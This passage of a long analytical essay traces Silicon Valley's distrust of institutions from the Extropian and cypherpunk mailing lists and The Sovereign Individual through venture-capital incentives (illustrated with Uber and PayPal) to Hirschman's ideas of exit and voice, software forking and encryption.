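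*Wired* followed in 1993, and Turner names Brand, Kevin Kelly, Howard Rheingold, Esther Dyson and John Perry Barlow among those who helped create it. Kelly, its executive editor, had previously edited Brand's quarterly magazine. *Wired* soon put Newt Gingrich on its cover. The New Communalists had given up on politics long before. Like Gingrich's Republicans, they already favored technically able elites and new businesses and were ready to reject traditional forms of governance. Turner therefore denies that business or the right had captured a left-wing movement.

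Turner's history is convincing about the distrust but less so about the individualism. Louis Rossetto, the founding editor of *Wired*, had written a favourable cover story on libertarianism for the *New York Times*' Sunday magazine in 1971, as Reason's *The Cyberselfish Revival Shows Libertarianism Continues To Be Misunderstood* points out, so he did not need Brand's circle to make him a libertarian. Turner's history probably explains the magazine's countercultural tone better than its libertarian politics.

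### The mailing lists

The second line was libertarian from the start. Max More developed Extropianism in the 1980s as a philosophy of using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, and eventually to settle space. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *How The Extropian Quest For Digital Cash Secured Our Trips*, More took inspiration from Ayn Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek, and held that no group of experts could understand and control something as complex as an economy. Some Extropians also learned to distrust government from experience. Phil Salin co-founded a private rocket company, Starstruck, which closed after one successful launch, and he blamed the subsidised Space Shuttle for undercutting its prices.

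The Extropians became interested in electronic money through David Chaum, a cryptographer outside their group. His company, DigiCash, was building a way for bank customers to make anonymous payments in ordinary currencies. In 1993 Hal Finney explained the system over seven pages of the magazine *Extropy* and warned that without such technology governments could gain much more power over people. Nick Szabo went to Amsterdam to work for DigiCash, according to *Digital Cash*, a chapter of Aaron van Wirdum's history *The Genesis Book*. By 1995 Max More was urging Extropians to combine Chaum's privacy with Hayek's proposal that private currencies should compete with those of states. The Extropians had gone beyond Chaum's aim of keeping governments from watching people's money and now wanted to stop governments from issuing it.

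The cypherpunks drew on the same people. May (1999) recalled that he and Eric Hughes called the first meetings, and that John Gilmore hosted the mailing list on his computer. Bitcoin Magazine describes May as an Extropian who recruited on the Extropians' list. In *Re: extortion via digital cash* (1996), May told a newcomer that members of both lists had already discussed the subject extensively, and named Finney, Szabo, Robin Hanson and David Friedman among the participants. He added that discussing an idea does not imply endorsing it, and that several of them were "quite concerned with the implications". The message is good evidence that the two lists shared a subject and some members, and that those members did not all reach the same conclusion.

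The two lines of descent met at least once. In May 1993 *Wired* put three masked cypherpunks on its cover, and hundreds of readers subscribed to the cypherpunks' mailing list. The list reached up to 2,000 people, according to *The Mailing List*, another chapter of van Wirdum's book. The Extropians' list was sometimes much smaller. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded figures showing 24 messages from 21 people in late May and early June, and teased Tim May that the list had gone quiet since he left it. One of the three most frequent posters used a WELL address, though an email address is weak evidence of a person's ideas.

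Szabo designed bit gold, Finney designed RPOW, and Wei Dai, who was active in both groups, designed b-money. All three were forms of digital money that needed no bank, and none succeeded. Their inventors had not fully worked out how users could agree on a single record of who owned what without trusting somebody to keep it, and they also struggled to control inflation. Bitcoin dealt with both problems. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, "almost certainly" took inspiration from the earlier designs. That is plausible, but it is an inference from how similar the designs are. CryptoCoinsNews reports that Finney, Szabo and Dai all denied being Nakamoto.

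The Extropians and the rationalists were also linked by people who took part in both communities. Extropians were arguing about advanced AI and human extinction by 1996. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, was posting on their mailing list in 1999, and some of that conversation moved to a more specialised list, SL4, and from there to LessWrong. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a 2026 LessWrong post, reproduces a list of notable members that includes Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Julian Assange of WikiLeaks. Future rationalists therefore had ample opportunity to absorb Extropian politics, but a membership list doesn't show whether they did.

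### *The Sovereign Individual*

Books can carry ideas to people who belong to no community. In 1997 James Dale Davidson, an American anti-tax activist who sold investment newsletters, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London, published *The Sovereign Individual*. They argued that technology was changing the "logic of violence", meaning roughly what people can gain or protect by force. A state can tax a farm because the farm cannot move. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected the wealth of the most capable people to become mobile enough to escape what they called "the clamoring hands of mass democracy", and they expected these people to then choose among governments much as investors choose among shares.

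*Sociology and the Politics of AI* (Gane and Burrows, 2026) lists the more specific predictions. Software would draw up contracts and select each person's news, and cheap automated agents would replace stable jobs. States would gradually withdraw from welfare, healthcare and pensions. The public would be angry about the flight of capital and come to hate the information elite. Personalised news and software agents that do paid work now exist. The central political prediction has been much less accurate, since rich countries still tax their citizens and pay pensions.

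Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has called *The Sovereign Individual* the most influential book he has read, and he wrote the preface to a new edition in 2020. In the preface he described AI as centralising and communist and cryptocurrency as libertarian, and sided with cryptocurrency. Gane and Burrows point out that he also backed OpenAI and built Palantir on AI, so he has evidently not used the book as a guide to investing.

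The book's influence is hard to judge. Gane and Burrows say they are tracing affinities between ideas and events and do not claim that one caused the other. But in the same article they write that the book has "demonstrably shaped the choices" of those who acted on it. Their evidence for this is mostly Thiel's praise and his later career. His praise shows that he values the book, but it is weaker evidence that the book changed what he did, because people often love a book because they already agree with it.

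### Why failure does not end the line

The communes collapsed and the early digital currencies never caught on, but each time someone tried again within about a decade. There are three likely reasons, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The ideas may recur partly because new people keep arriving who did not see the earlier failures. In *Don't Be Evil*, Turner compares Silicon Valley to an island where people tend to stay for ten years and then leave, and he believed that about 40% of its residents at the time had been born outside the United States. A student who subscribed to the cypherpunk list because of a magazine cover in 1993 had probably never watched a commune fall apart. But it is an inference that turnover makes a community forget its failures, and the WELL is a counterexample. Its managers remembered the end of The Farm very well, and its members tried again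 even though they knew the history and discussed it online under titles such as "Communes—Past, Present and Pluperfect".

Many of the texts also survive. In *Re: Nextropians* (1999), Yudkowsky was horrified to learn that nobody had archived the early years of the Extropians' list, and compared the loss to the burning of an ancient library. Dai later put a copy of the remaining archive online. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user, pieced together most issues of *Extropy* from 1988 to 1996, because newcomers had little access to them. By 2026 anyone could browse some 130,000 of the list's messages. It is less clear whether many people read them. One commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong history of early ideas about AI, said that most people there probably had little interest in history for its own sake. A short manifesto, or a book with a famous investor's preface, is likely to reach far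 more newcomers than an archive.

The third reason is that people can blame the tools for a failure and keep the idea. Turner says that many former commune members stayed in the Bay Area, needed work, and found it in the growing computer industry. Brand called computers "the new LSD". On Turner's reading, Brand's circle hoped that computers would do what drugs and communes had not. Ramón Sender Barayón, an artist who joined the WELL early, said it reminded him of the open-land communes he had visited in the 1960s, and described it as an attempt to become "a disembodied tribe". Brand's phrase and Sender Barayón's memory are on record, but the claim that people in general explain failure this way is a generalisation from a handful of cases.

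Sometimes projects fail because of their tools. The digital currencies of the 1990s had technical gaps that Bitcoin later filled, so the people who kept trying were right, at least in believing that such money could work. But if Turner is right that the communes failed because they lacked rules for sharing work and resources, better equipment would not have saved them. Someone inside a struggling project would find it hard to tell which kind of problem it had, and a community of engineers will naturally look for a technical fault first.

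### How much shared ancestry proves

Two groups can share ideas because one learned from the other, or because both learned from the society around them. Tjalve favours the second explanation in *West of Government*. She traces distrust of central government to the Puritans, who left Europe's churches and kings behind, and to the nineteenth-century belief that the western frontier produced a freer kind of person. She argues that Silicon Valley and Donald Trump's supporters both drew on these older ideas. Her evidence is impressionistic and comes largely from a summer of yoga classes and second-hand books in Berkeley, but her explanation fits the finding that European tech workers do not share the anti-establishment views of American ones. It does not explain why the communities in this history were so much more radical than most Americans, or than most programmers. The publications and mailing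 lists still seem necessary to explain that, and they may have worked by giving a common American attitude a technical programme.

In Jacobin's *Cyberlibertarians' Digital Deletion of the Left*, David Golumbia argued that people on the left adopt digital projects whose politics come from the right. One of his examples was open-source software, which the libertarian Eric Raymond helped to start as a more commercial version of Richard Stallman's free software. Golumbia cited the historian of economics Philip Mirowski, who compared libertarian politics to a set of Russian dolls in which people in the outer dolls need not, and often must not, understand their connection to those nearer the centre.

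A weakness of Golumbia's nested-doll account is that nobody can show it doesn't apply to her. If a socialist programmer explains that she writes encryption software to protect dissidents, Golumbia can reply that people in the outer dolls always believe such things. *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, a review of his later book, makes a similar complaint. Golumbia discussed Edward Snowden for about forty pages without citing anything Snowden had written, although Snowden had published a memoir. The surveys also fit Golumbia's account poorly. Most founders and employees in American technology want to tax the rich more heavily, so they did not inherit all of right-wing economics.

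Golumbia made a better argument, based on who benefits from a project rather than where its ideas came from. He argued that the defeat of SOPA and PIPA, two American bills against online piracy, served some corporations at the expense of others that own films and music. Google had supported the campaign against the bills. Anyone can check a claim like this by looking at who gains when a project succeeds. By that standard, a left-wing project may deserve criticism whoever founded it, and a project founded by a libertarian may not.

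Paulina Borsook, an early writer for *Wired*, was more concerned with the industry's culture. Her book *Cyberselfish* (2000) attacked what she saw as its pervasive libertarianism. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, reviewed the book harshly in 2000 and repeated its objections when the book drew new attention in 2025. The reviewer wrote that Borsook ignored the subjects libertarians cared about most, such as drug laws, education, foreign policy and trade, and that she accused them of opposing cooperation when they oppose only forced cooperation.

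Borsook thought that libertarianism appealed to engineers because they like to fix things and get them right. The reviewer's most interesting objection is that an engineer typically looks for the single best design, whereas libertarians believe in spontaneous order, which emerges from many people's separate choices without anyone designing it. Hayek blamed the engineering mentality for socialism and central planning. The objection describes libertarian doctrine correctly, and More, at least, understood the point. It is less decisive about engineers in general, because many people hold inconsistent views.

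Reason also argues that much of what people now dislike about large technology companies, such as helping governments with surveillance or courting President Trump, is not libertarian. That seems right too, and it would be a mistake to call everything objectionable in the industry libertarian. But the argument does not answer Borsook's complaint, shared by Barbrook and Cameron, that an industry built partly on public money talks as though government had only ever hindered it.

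In 2023 computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they link to AI: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will soon be far more intelligent than humans), modern cosmism (which envisions humanity spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism (the use of evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly morally). In a 2024 paper they argued that these movements form one overlapping group that grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and that its adherents use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

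The mailing lists support part of Gebru and Torres's argument, because the same names appear in several of the movements. Critics mostly dispute what follows from that overlap. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, objected that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist, although the argument implied that he was great friends with them. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes argued that some of the movements have incompatible tenets. Brennan and Habryka are close to the groups they defend, which is a reason to check their facts but does not affect whether their reasoning is valid.

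Shared ancestry is weak evidence of shared belief. A person who spent years on a libertarian mailing list is more likely than a stranger to have picked up its politics, but what that person now says and does can easily outweigh this history. Gebru and Torres's bundle includes some people who want to build advanced AI as quickly as possible and others who expect it to kill everyone. Finding out which of them would accept a regulator requires asking about their present views.

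## How start-up finance rewards working around existing rules

Most people in technology have never read May's manifesto or heard of Extropianism, but many have worked at a company that had to persuade investors it could overturn an industry. The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks those pitches have mattered more than the manifestos. In *No Exit Opportunities* (American Affairs, 2024), he calls business models "the most important carrier wave of the Silicon Valley philosophy".

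### From a business plan to a theory of history

Farrell argues, roughly, that a founder notices that rules protect the existing firms in a trade, such as taxis, and builds a company to get around them. She has to justify this to investors, staff, journalists and regulators, and her justification tends to broaden. At first she claims only that the taxi rules are out of date, but later she claims that most rules are, and that history is a long fight between people who build things and people who guard old privileges.

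The start-up societies Balaji Srinivasan proposes would compete for members much as start-up companies compete for customers. They would run on cryptocurrency technology, in which he has invested heavily. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in cryptocurrency and AI, and his manifesto describes slowing AI down as a form of murder.

Farrell doesn't think these men are cynics. He cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who found that people can easily build a case so persuasive that they miss its flaws themselves. He thinks idealism makes this worse when people's ideals match how they make their living.

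Interviews support the claim of sincerity. Winecoff and Lenhard (2023), in *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters*, interviewed 21 people building blockchain projects and 8 people investing in them, mostly in North America, as cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2022. Many said they wanted to give users control of their own data and money and to spread power more widely. They also admitted that the way projects raised money created conflicts of interest that threatened these goals. The researchers found people through their own contacts and at industry events, and a swindler would have been unlikely to confess to them. Still, the admissions are a problem for Farrell's argument, because ideals that the business model had simply produced should have fitted it better.

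### Why funds prefer long shots

A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, universities and wealthy people, buys shares in young companies, and usually has to sell them within ten to twelve years. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. The researchers had to estimate many of the sale prices, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

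Investors are also bad at telling the two groups apart in advance. At one successful firm, the partners scored every company when they first invested, and the correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. An investor who can't identify the winner needs every company in the fund to be capable of becoming one. *Adventure Capital* (Pollman, 2024) quotes Peter Thiel making this point and adding that the rule eliminates the vast majority of possible investments. A company that will probably triple in value is therefore not very attractive. Birch (2022) connects this reasoning to the recent emphasis on growing start-ups quickly until they dominate their markets.

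Limited liability, the rule that shareholders don't normally owe a company's debts, caps investors' losses. A fund that invests $1 million can lose no more than that, but by Pollman's account it might gain a hundred times as much or more. If the company harms people and then goes bankrupt, those people may have nobody to collect compensation from.

Founders have more to lose from a gamble than funds do, because each founder has only one company. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that investors therefore persuade founders to take risks through an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues the risky strategy, and in return the investors let her sell some shares early, keep her in her job when the company struggles, and soften the consequences for her if it fails. Two founders of the discount website Groupon, for example, sold $300 million and $133 million of their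 shares before the company went public. Broughman and Wansley support their theory with a formal model and a series of cases, so it is unclear how often investors push founders to take risks. If they are right, some of the willingness to take legal risks comes from how funds make money, regardless of the founder's temperament or politics.

Rules often protect somebody's profits. Many American cities issued a small, fixed number of taxi licences and set the fares. A company that ignored such limits would find waiting customers and face no competition for them from companies that obeyed the law. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) apply the title term to any business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. For example, Airbnb needed cities to allow short-term rentals, and Tesla needed states to let a carmaker sell directly to drivers.

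### A worked example

Suppose a fund can make an investment that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of returning 30. The expected return is 3, so the fund expects a net gain of 2. Now suppose each failure also costs outsiders, such as customers who lose their deposits, a total of 5. The chance of failure is 90%, so the expected cost to outsiders is 4.5, and the expected result for everyone together is 3 − 1 − 4.5 = −2.5. The fund will still make the investment because it pays none of the 4.5.

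If each failure costs outsiders an amount *c*, the expected result for everyone is 2 − 0.9*c*.

| Cost to outsiders of each failure | Fund's expected gain | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2.2 | 2 | about 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −2.5 |

The fund gains the same amount in every row, so it has no financial reason to find out which row describes its bet. But a ban on all such bets would also stop the good ones. When a photo-sharing company fails, outsiders usually lose very little, so investors who learned their habits from such companies had little reason to worry about outsiders. The same habits are much more dangerous when a company holds people's savings.

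The fund may also turn down safer plans. If the same company could follow a cautious strategy with a 60% chance of returning 3 and no risk to outsiders, the expected gain would be 0.8. The fund would still prefer the long shot because its expected gain is higher. The long shot would be better overall only if each failure cost outsiders less than about 1.3.

So far the example has ignored how success affects outsiders. Customers may gain far more than they pay. With an outside cost of 5 per failure, a success would have to bring outsiders benefits worth 25 for the bet to break even. But some of the 30 may come directly at existing firms' expense. If 10 of it does, the expected result for everyone combined falls by 1. Anyone judging a real company would need estimates of all these amounts, and they are hard to get.

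### Uber

Uber offered rides in many cities without first getting the local taxi rules changed, and it charged less than the rides cost to provide. Barry and Pollman cite 2015 figures showing that it had lost $470 million on $410 million of revenue. Cheap rides could win political supporters as well as customers, so the losses helped Uber become what Barry and Pollman call "too big to ban."

In New York in 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting Uber's growth. Uber gave free rides to people going to protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app that purported to show how long passengers would wait under the mayor's plan, and consistently predicted twenty-five minutes. The city received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. When Portland, Oregon, resisted in 2014, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs.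 Portland's mayor said that Uber had "basically forced their way into the market".

Uber was worth about $76 billion after its first day of trading, and Broughman and Wansley report that the venture firm Benchmark made $5.8 billion. Working around existing rules ruined other companies. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers, lost in the Supreme Court in June 2014 and was bankrupt by November. Barry and Pollman observe that many of the best-known failures, including the file-sharing service Napster, were fighting national laws in federal courts. User petitions put little pressure on federal judges, who serve for life.

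While two Uber executives awaited trial in Paris, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that disruptive technology can improve the law as well as the service. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) also argues that lawbreaking by companies can create opportunities for democratic feedback. These defences are most convincing where a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture. A taxi commission that protects licence owners may never hear from passengers who can't find a cab, and Uber gave those passengers a way to complain by email. But investors were subsidising the fares the passengers defended, and Uber supplied the information they used, so their emails are a poor guide to what they would have wanted at full price. It is also hard to see why a company should decide which laws to suspend while everybody else argues about them.

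State and local governments continued to regulate the taxi business after Uber succeeded, changing their laws or writing new ones to cover companies like it. Uber's financing and the limits on taxi licences are nearly enough to explain what its founders did, whatever they thought about the state.

### PayPal

PayPal is a better example of a company that began with a philosophy. Its founders hoped to displace the US dollar, although Farrell notes that Thiel later admitted they hadn't really understood how international currencies worked. In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, Thiel described the founding vision as a new world currency free from government control.

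The company that survived did something much more modest. It moved dollars between people who bought and sold things online, paid new users to join, and eventually held state licences to transmit money. Governments continued to issue currencies as before, and eBay bought the company in 2002.

Payment companies also have a reason to be more careful than taxi companies. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony that can lead to prison. Barry and Pollman say this has made mobile payment companies less willing to test the licensing rules. A fund can offset financial losses by investing in many companies, but that doesn't protect a founder from prison.

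Farrell writes that in Silicon Valley "practice preceded justification". This fits Uber well but PayPal poorly, because Thiel was a libertarian before he had a payments business. Some people seem to choose businesses that match their strong beliefs, while others seem to start with ordinary beliefs and develop stronger ones at work. Published essays and investment portfolios can't show how common each is. The two cases suggest that penalties and profits predict whether a company will defy the law better than its founder's philosophy does.

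### The help that is easy to overlook

Venture capital itself grew with considerable help from legislation. After the Second World War, the first serious American fund invested in companies working on technology developed for the war. In 1958 Congress offered cheap loans and tax advantages to funds that backed small businesses. In 1979 the Department of Labor, after heavy lobbying by venture capitalists, let pension funds invest in venture capital. According to Pollman, new commitments to venture funds rose from $100–200 million a year in the 1970s to more than $4 billion a year in the 1980s. Later changes made it easier for private companies to pay employees in shares and to delay going public.

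An investor could read part of this history as a case for keeping government out. The 1958 programme came with so many restrictions that most of its funds gave up on technology. By 1966, only 3.5% of the companies they backed worked in applied science. The model that worked came from Arthur Rock, who in 1957 had helped eight engineers leave the laboratory of their tyrannical boss, William Shockley, and found Fairchild Semiconductor. Reason's *How Venture Capital Made the Future* recounts that he called his money "liberation capital". In the 1960s he and a partner raised just over $3 million from about thirty wealthy people, avoiding government loans and the rules attached to them. But his fund was a limited partnership, a form created by state law, and it would have been worth little without courts to enforce its contracts.

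The government was often the customer too. In the early 1960s the Minuteman missile and Apollo space programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms made. Barbrook and Cameron complained in 1995 that the industry forgot such facts. *The Code* (2019), by the historian Margaret O'Mara, offers an explanation based on how federal money reached the Valley. It came indirectly, through universities and private contractors that competed for it, and left recipients with a great deal of freedom. An engineer at a private contractor that had beaten rivals for the work could reasonably feel that she worked in a free market.

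Research support is also easy to miss because it often comes years before the product. Google's founders developed their search method at Stanford, partly with money from the National Science Foundation. Stanford owned the patent and licensed it to them. An investor who met them in 1999 saw two clever students with a company, and the people who had approved the grant were no longer involved.

Government also helps technology companies by protecting them from lawsuits. The 1996 telecommunications law that enraged Barlow contained Section 230, under which websites are generally not liable for what their users post. Section 230 outlasted the law's indecency provisions, and it let social media companies grow without checking every message for libel. A founder remembers the official who refused her a permit, and she may be right to object, but she is unlikely to notice the thousands of lawsuits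 that Section 230 prevented.

### How much the explanation covers

If financing shapes beliefs, we would expect founders to oppose rules that could stop or slow a company, but not necessarily government in general. The 2017 survey fits this fairly well. Most founders opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company but favoured higher taxes on people as rich as themselves. An income tax takes a share of the gains from success but barely changes the chance of success, whereas a licensing rule can put a company out of business at the start. Founders motivated simply by greed would oppose both. Farrell's grander theories of history appear mainly in the writings of a few famous investors, and the survey gives little reason to think that most founders share them.

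Established companies have different incentives. Barry and Pollman point out that a firm with a steady profit has more to lose from a sudden change in the law, and may fear the publicity from breaking it. It may even want regulation, if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't. According to Farrell, after its antitrust case in the 1990s Microsoft built relationships with governments and encouraged regulators to act against its competitors. He adds that Andreessen's firm has accused the big AI companies of using regulation to keep newcomers out. So someone who resisted regulators when her company was small might reasonably welcome them once it is large.

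Venture finance cannot explain why the communes and the cypherpunks distrusted institutions, because they had no venture investors. Investors' dependence on rare successes also did not make start-ups defiant straight away. Funds have relied on such successes since the 1960s, but Barry and Pollman say that start-ups largely avoided politics until the decade or so before they wrote. By then, smartphones were letting software companies enter trades that cities regulate closely, such as taxis and lodging, and there was far more money to pay for long fights with regulators. Venture capital kept growing and, according to The New Republic, equalled 11% of nonresidential fixed investment in 2021, compared with an average of under 2% between 1980 and 2007.

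Other countries also have venture capital. Pollman notes that China's venture market developed through heavy government intervention, and investors there presumably want hundredfold returns too. The financing model can evidently coexist with close dependence on the state. It probably does more to spread and fund anti-institutional ideas where people already hold them than to create them.

### When the start-up needs the state

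Advanced AI has weakened one condition of the older start-up model, which is that products are cheap to test. Kerr and colleagues explain that venture investors like such products, which is why most of them gave up on solar and biofuel plants. A leading AI company has to spend billions of dollars on computing before it knows how good its next system will be. It also needs electricity, building permits and chips that are subject to government export controls. Like the farm in *The Sovereign Individual*, a data centre can't be moved out of a tax collector's reach.

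In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that venture investors and AI companies sustain each other with promises too distant for anyone to check, and that this advances a cyberlibertarian programme in which regulation looks obsolete. The paper analyses statements by leading figures in AI but has no data on how investors decide. Its doubts about whether the technology is feasible already look dated. Belsunces Gonçalves is right that a vast and distant prize suits investors who depend on rare successes, but says less about how much these companies now want from government.

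At the White House in January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. By July the Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former senior executive at PayPal, became the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency that year, and Musk spent several months working in government.

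Each of these arrangements makes it more expensive for a company to stay away from the state. Companies still have reason to dislike rules that delay their products, but one with friends in office can try to have a rule repealed instead of ignoring it. It also has more to lose if those friends turn against it, since a customer as large as the Defense Department is hard to replace.

If Farrell is right that the philosophy follows the business model, we would expect people in technology to talk less now about escaping government and more about directing it. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* described this change in 2025. But rivalry with China and the result of the 2024 election could also explain the change, so it does not show that the business model was responsible.

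## How software makes leaving look easier than reform

The cypherpunks had no venture investors, but they wrote software, and people who write software can abandon a project they dislike far more easily than most people can leave a school or a country. This may be one reason so many technologists see reforming an institution as wasted effort. They borrowed the terms "exit" and "voice" from the economist Albert Hirschman, who was much less confident about leaving than they are.

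### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) is about what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called *exit*, or complain and try to change it from within, which he called *voice*. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain.

Economists generally like exit, because a restaurant owner who loses customers learns that the food is bad. Hirschman noticed that exit can also protect bad management. In Nigeria, the railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about quality, and would have complained the most, switched to trucks, and the loss hardly affected the railways because public money covered it.

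Suppose a school has 100 families, and 10 of them complain about poor teaching. The head will act if at least 8 families complain, or if 30 leave and the budget suffers. Then a private school opens nearby and the 10 complainers move to it. Too few families have left to make the head act, and nobody is pressing for improvement any more. The damage depends more on which families leave than on how many, because if 10 families chosen at random had left instead, about 9 complainers would have remained and the head would still have had to act.

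Technologists who cite Hirschman often omit this point, but some rulers have understood it well. strategy+business' *Exit strategies* quotes his remark that Latin American rulers long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile. But in 1993 Hirschman acknowledged that growing emigration from East Germany in 1989 had driven people who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change, according to Wikipedia's article on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. One difference may be that East Germany needed the people it was losing, whereas the Latin American rulers were glad to see their critics go.

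People also seem to complain more where they have fewer alternatives. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) studied tweets to large American airlines and found that complaints rose when flights ran late, especially in markets that one airline dominated. Programmers have many alternatives for much of their working lives, so they may get less practice at voice than other people do.

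The ease of copying code cannot be the whole explanation, because European developers copy it just as easily and the surveys found no special distrust of the establishment among them. An American preference that Hirschman described in his chapter on the United States may explain the difference. He thought Americans unusually favored "the neatness of exit over the messiness and heartbreak of voice", and he traced this to emigration from Europe and the western frontier, which Tjalve also gives as the roots of their distrust of government. He saw the hippies of his time as part of this tradition, although he thought their conspicuous way of leaving was closer to voice than earlier emigration had been. So software probably gives people who already like the idea of leaving institutions daily evidence that leaving works, rather than making them want to leave.

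### How cheap exit gets more expensive

The easiest way to leave a software project is to copy the program and change the copy. Unlike a family leaving a village, who can't copy their house, a programmer can take a perfect copy of the program. Copying takes almost no time or money, leaves the original intact for the people still using it, and doesn't require persuading a committee first.

An open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance to copy, change and redistribute the code, so a group that dislikes how a project is going can *fork* it, which means copying it and continuing under different rules. The group gets all of the code but usually not the name, the users or most of the other contributors, and from then on it has to fix the security holes itself.

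Two forks show how differently this can turn out. In 1997 developers frustrated by slow progress on the GNU C compiler, a widely used programming tool, started a rival version called EGCS. It improved faster, and in 1999 the Free Software Foundation, which ran the original project, adopted the fork as the official version, so exit worked as a form of voice. In 2010 many of the most active volunteers on the office suite OpenOffice left after Oracle acquired the company behind it, and created LibreOffice. LibreOffice flourished, but by 2016 OpenOffice had so few developers that the head of the project publicly raised the possibility of closing it. Many people still downloaded OpenOffice because they knew the name, which put them in the same position as the families who stayed at the school.

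Changing employers is harder still, because a programmer leaves her code and her colleagues behind. It is still fairly easy in California, where courts generally refuse, under a law from 1872, to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. In his 2013 talk, *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit*, Srinivasan named this rule as one of the things that had shaped the Valley. He was right, but the rule is also an example of a legislature and courts making exit easy.

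Founding a rival company is the most expensive of these exits, and Srinivasan used Google as his example. He said Larry Page and Sergey Brin could never have reformed Microsoft from inside as employees 26,000 and 26,001, but once they had succeeded on their own, Microsoft imitated them. The example is weaker than it looks, partly because Page and Brin had never worked at Microsoft and so never left it. The federal government was also suing Microsoft under antitrust law when they founded Google in 1998, which may have made Microsoft more careful with new rivals.

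Exit gets harder as more of what people value depends on other people, so it is a mistake to assume that leaving a country will be easy because leaving a code repository was. Exit can still be the better choice. Carson (2025), in *Exit and Voice*, criticises right-wing libertarians for preferring exit to voice, but accepts that getting around a bad policy is often easier than changing it through politics.

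### What encryption changes

Encryption lets people avoid some kinds of control without moving elsewhere. A judge can order a telephone company to record a call, but if the two phones encrypt it with keys that only they hold, the company has nothing readable to hand over. The government can order the company to redesign its product, but people can keep using copies of older or foreign programs. This makes orders to intermediaries much harder to enforce, especially secret orders that cover many people at once. This protection may matter more to a dissident in a dictatorship than any written right.

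The government can still arrest a dissident who uses encryption, search her phone while it is unlocked, or threaten to take her house. A person who receives secret payments in Bitcoin but owes rent in dollars normally needs an exchange, which needs a bank account, and the government can revoke the bank's licence. In 2022 American investigators seized bitcoin worth about $3.6 billion that hackers had stolen from an exchange. They used a search warrant to get into a suspect's online storage and found the keys there, so they did not have to break the encryption.

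In 2013, Srinivasan said that 3D printing would make it impossible to ban physical objects, and that governments could not seize deposits, as Cyprus had just done, "if everyone's on Bitcoin". The second prediction depends on everyone using Bitcoin, but most people still get their wages and pay their taxes in government money. Hedoin describes a wider belief that once software executes contracts and authenticates property, nobody will need the state to do so. But software can fully execute a contract only if everything the contract requires happens inside computers.

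### The successes and what supported them

Believers in exit can point to large successes, and they may be proudest of the fight over encryption in the 1990s. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while leaving the government able to decrypt them. The researcher Matt Blaze found a way around this feature in 1994, and the plan failed. By early 2000 the government had relaxed most of its export controls. In the cypherpunks' view, people who wrote and shared code had beaten a bad law, and the public got secure online banking and shopping as a result.

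That account is largely true, but it omits the people who tried to change the rules through institutions. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and a federal judge ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Software companies lobbied Congress because export controls on encryption were costing them foreign sales. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, held an open competition to choose the standard cipher that now protects much of the internet's traffic. Free code made the controls hard to enforce, and lawsuits and lobbying made it safe for ordinary companies to build encryption into their products.

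Linux and other open-source programs run most of the world's web servers. An essay for the Cato Institute favors open-source AI models because people can copy and modify them and run them on their own hardware, which makes it harder for established companies to control the technology. The essay still calls for "decentralized institutions", and points out that online projects have their own norms, reputations and ways of flagging fraud.

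Open source also depends on older institutions. A licence that requires people to share their changes relies on copyright law, and in 2008 an American appeals court confirmed that people who break such conditions can be liable for infringement. Linus Torvalds and a hierarchy of maintainers decide what goes into Linux, and companies pay most of the people who write it. Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a complete operating system around Linux, has a written constitution and elects its leader every year. The right to fork still limits what leaders can do, because one who behaves badly enough can lose the project. But forks are rare, and most disagreements end with a decision after some argument.

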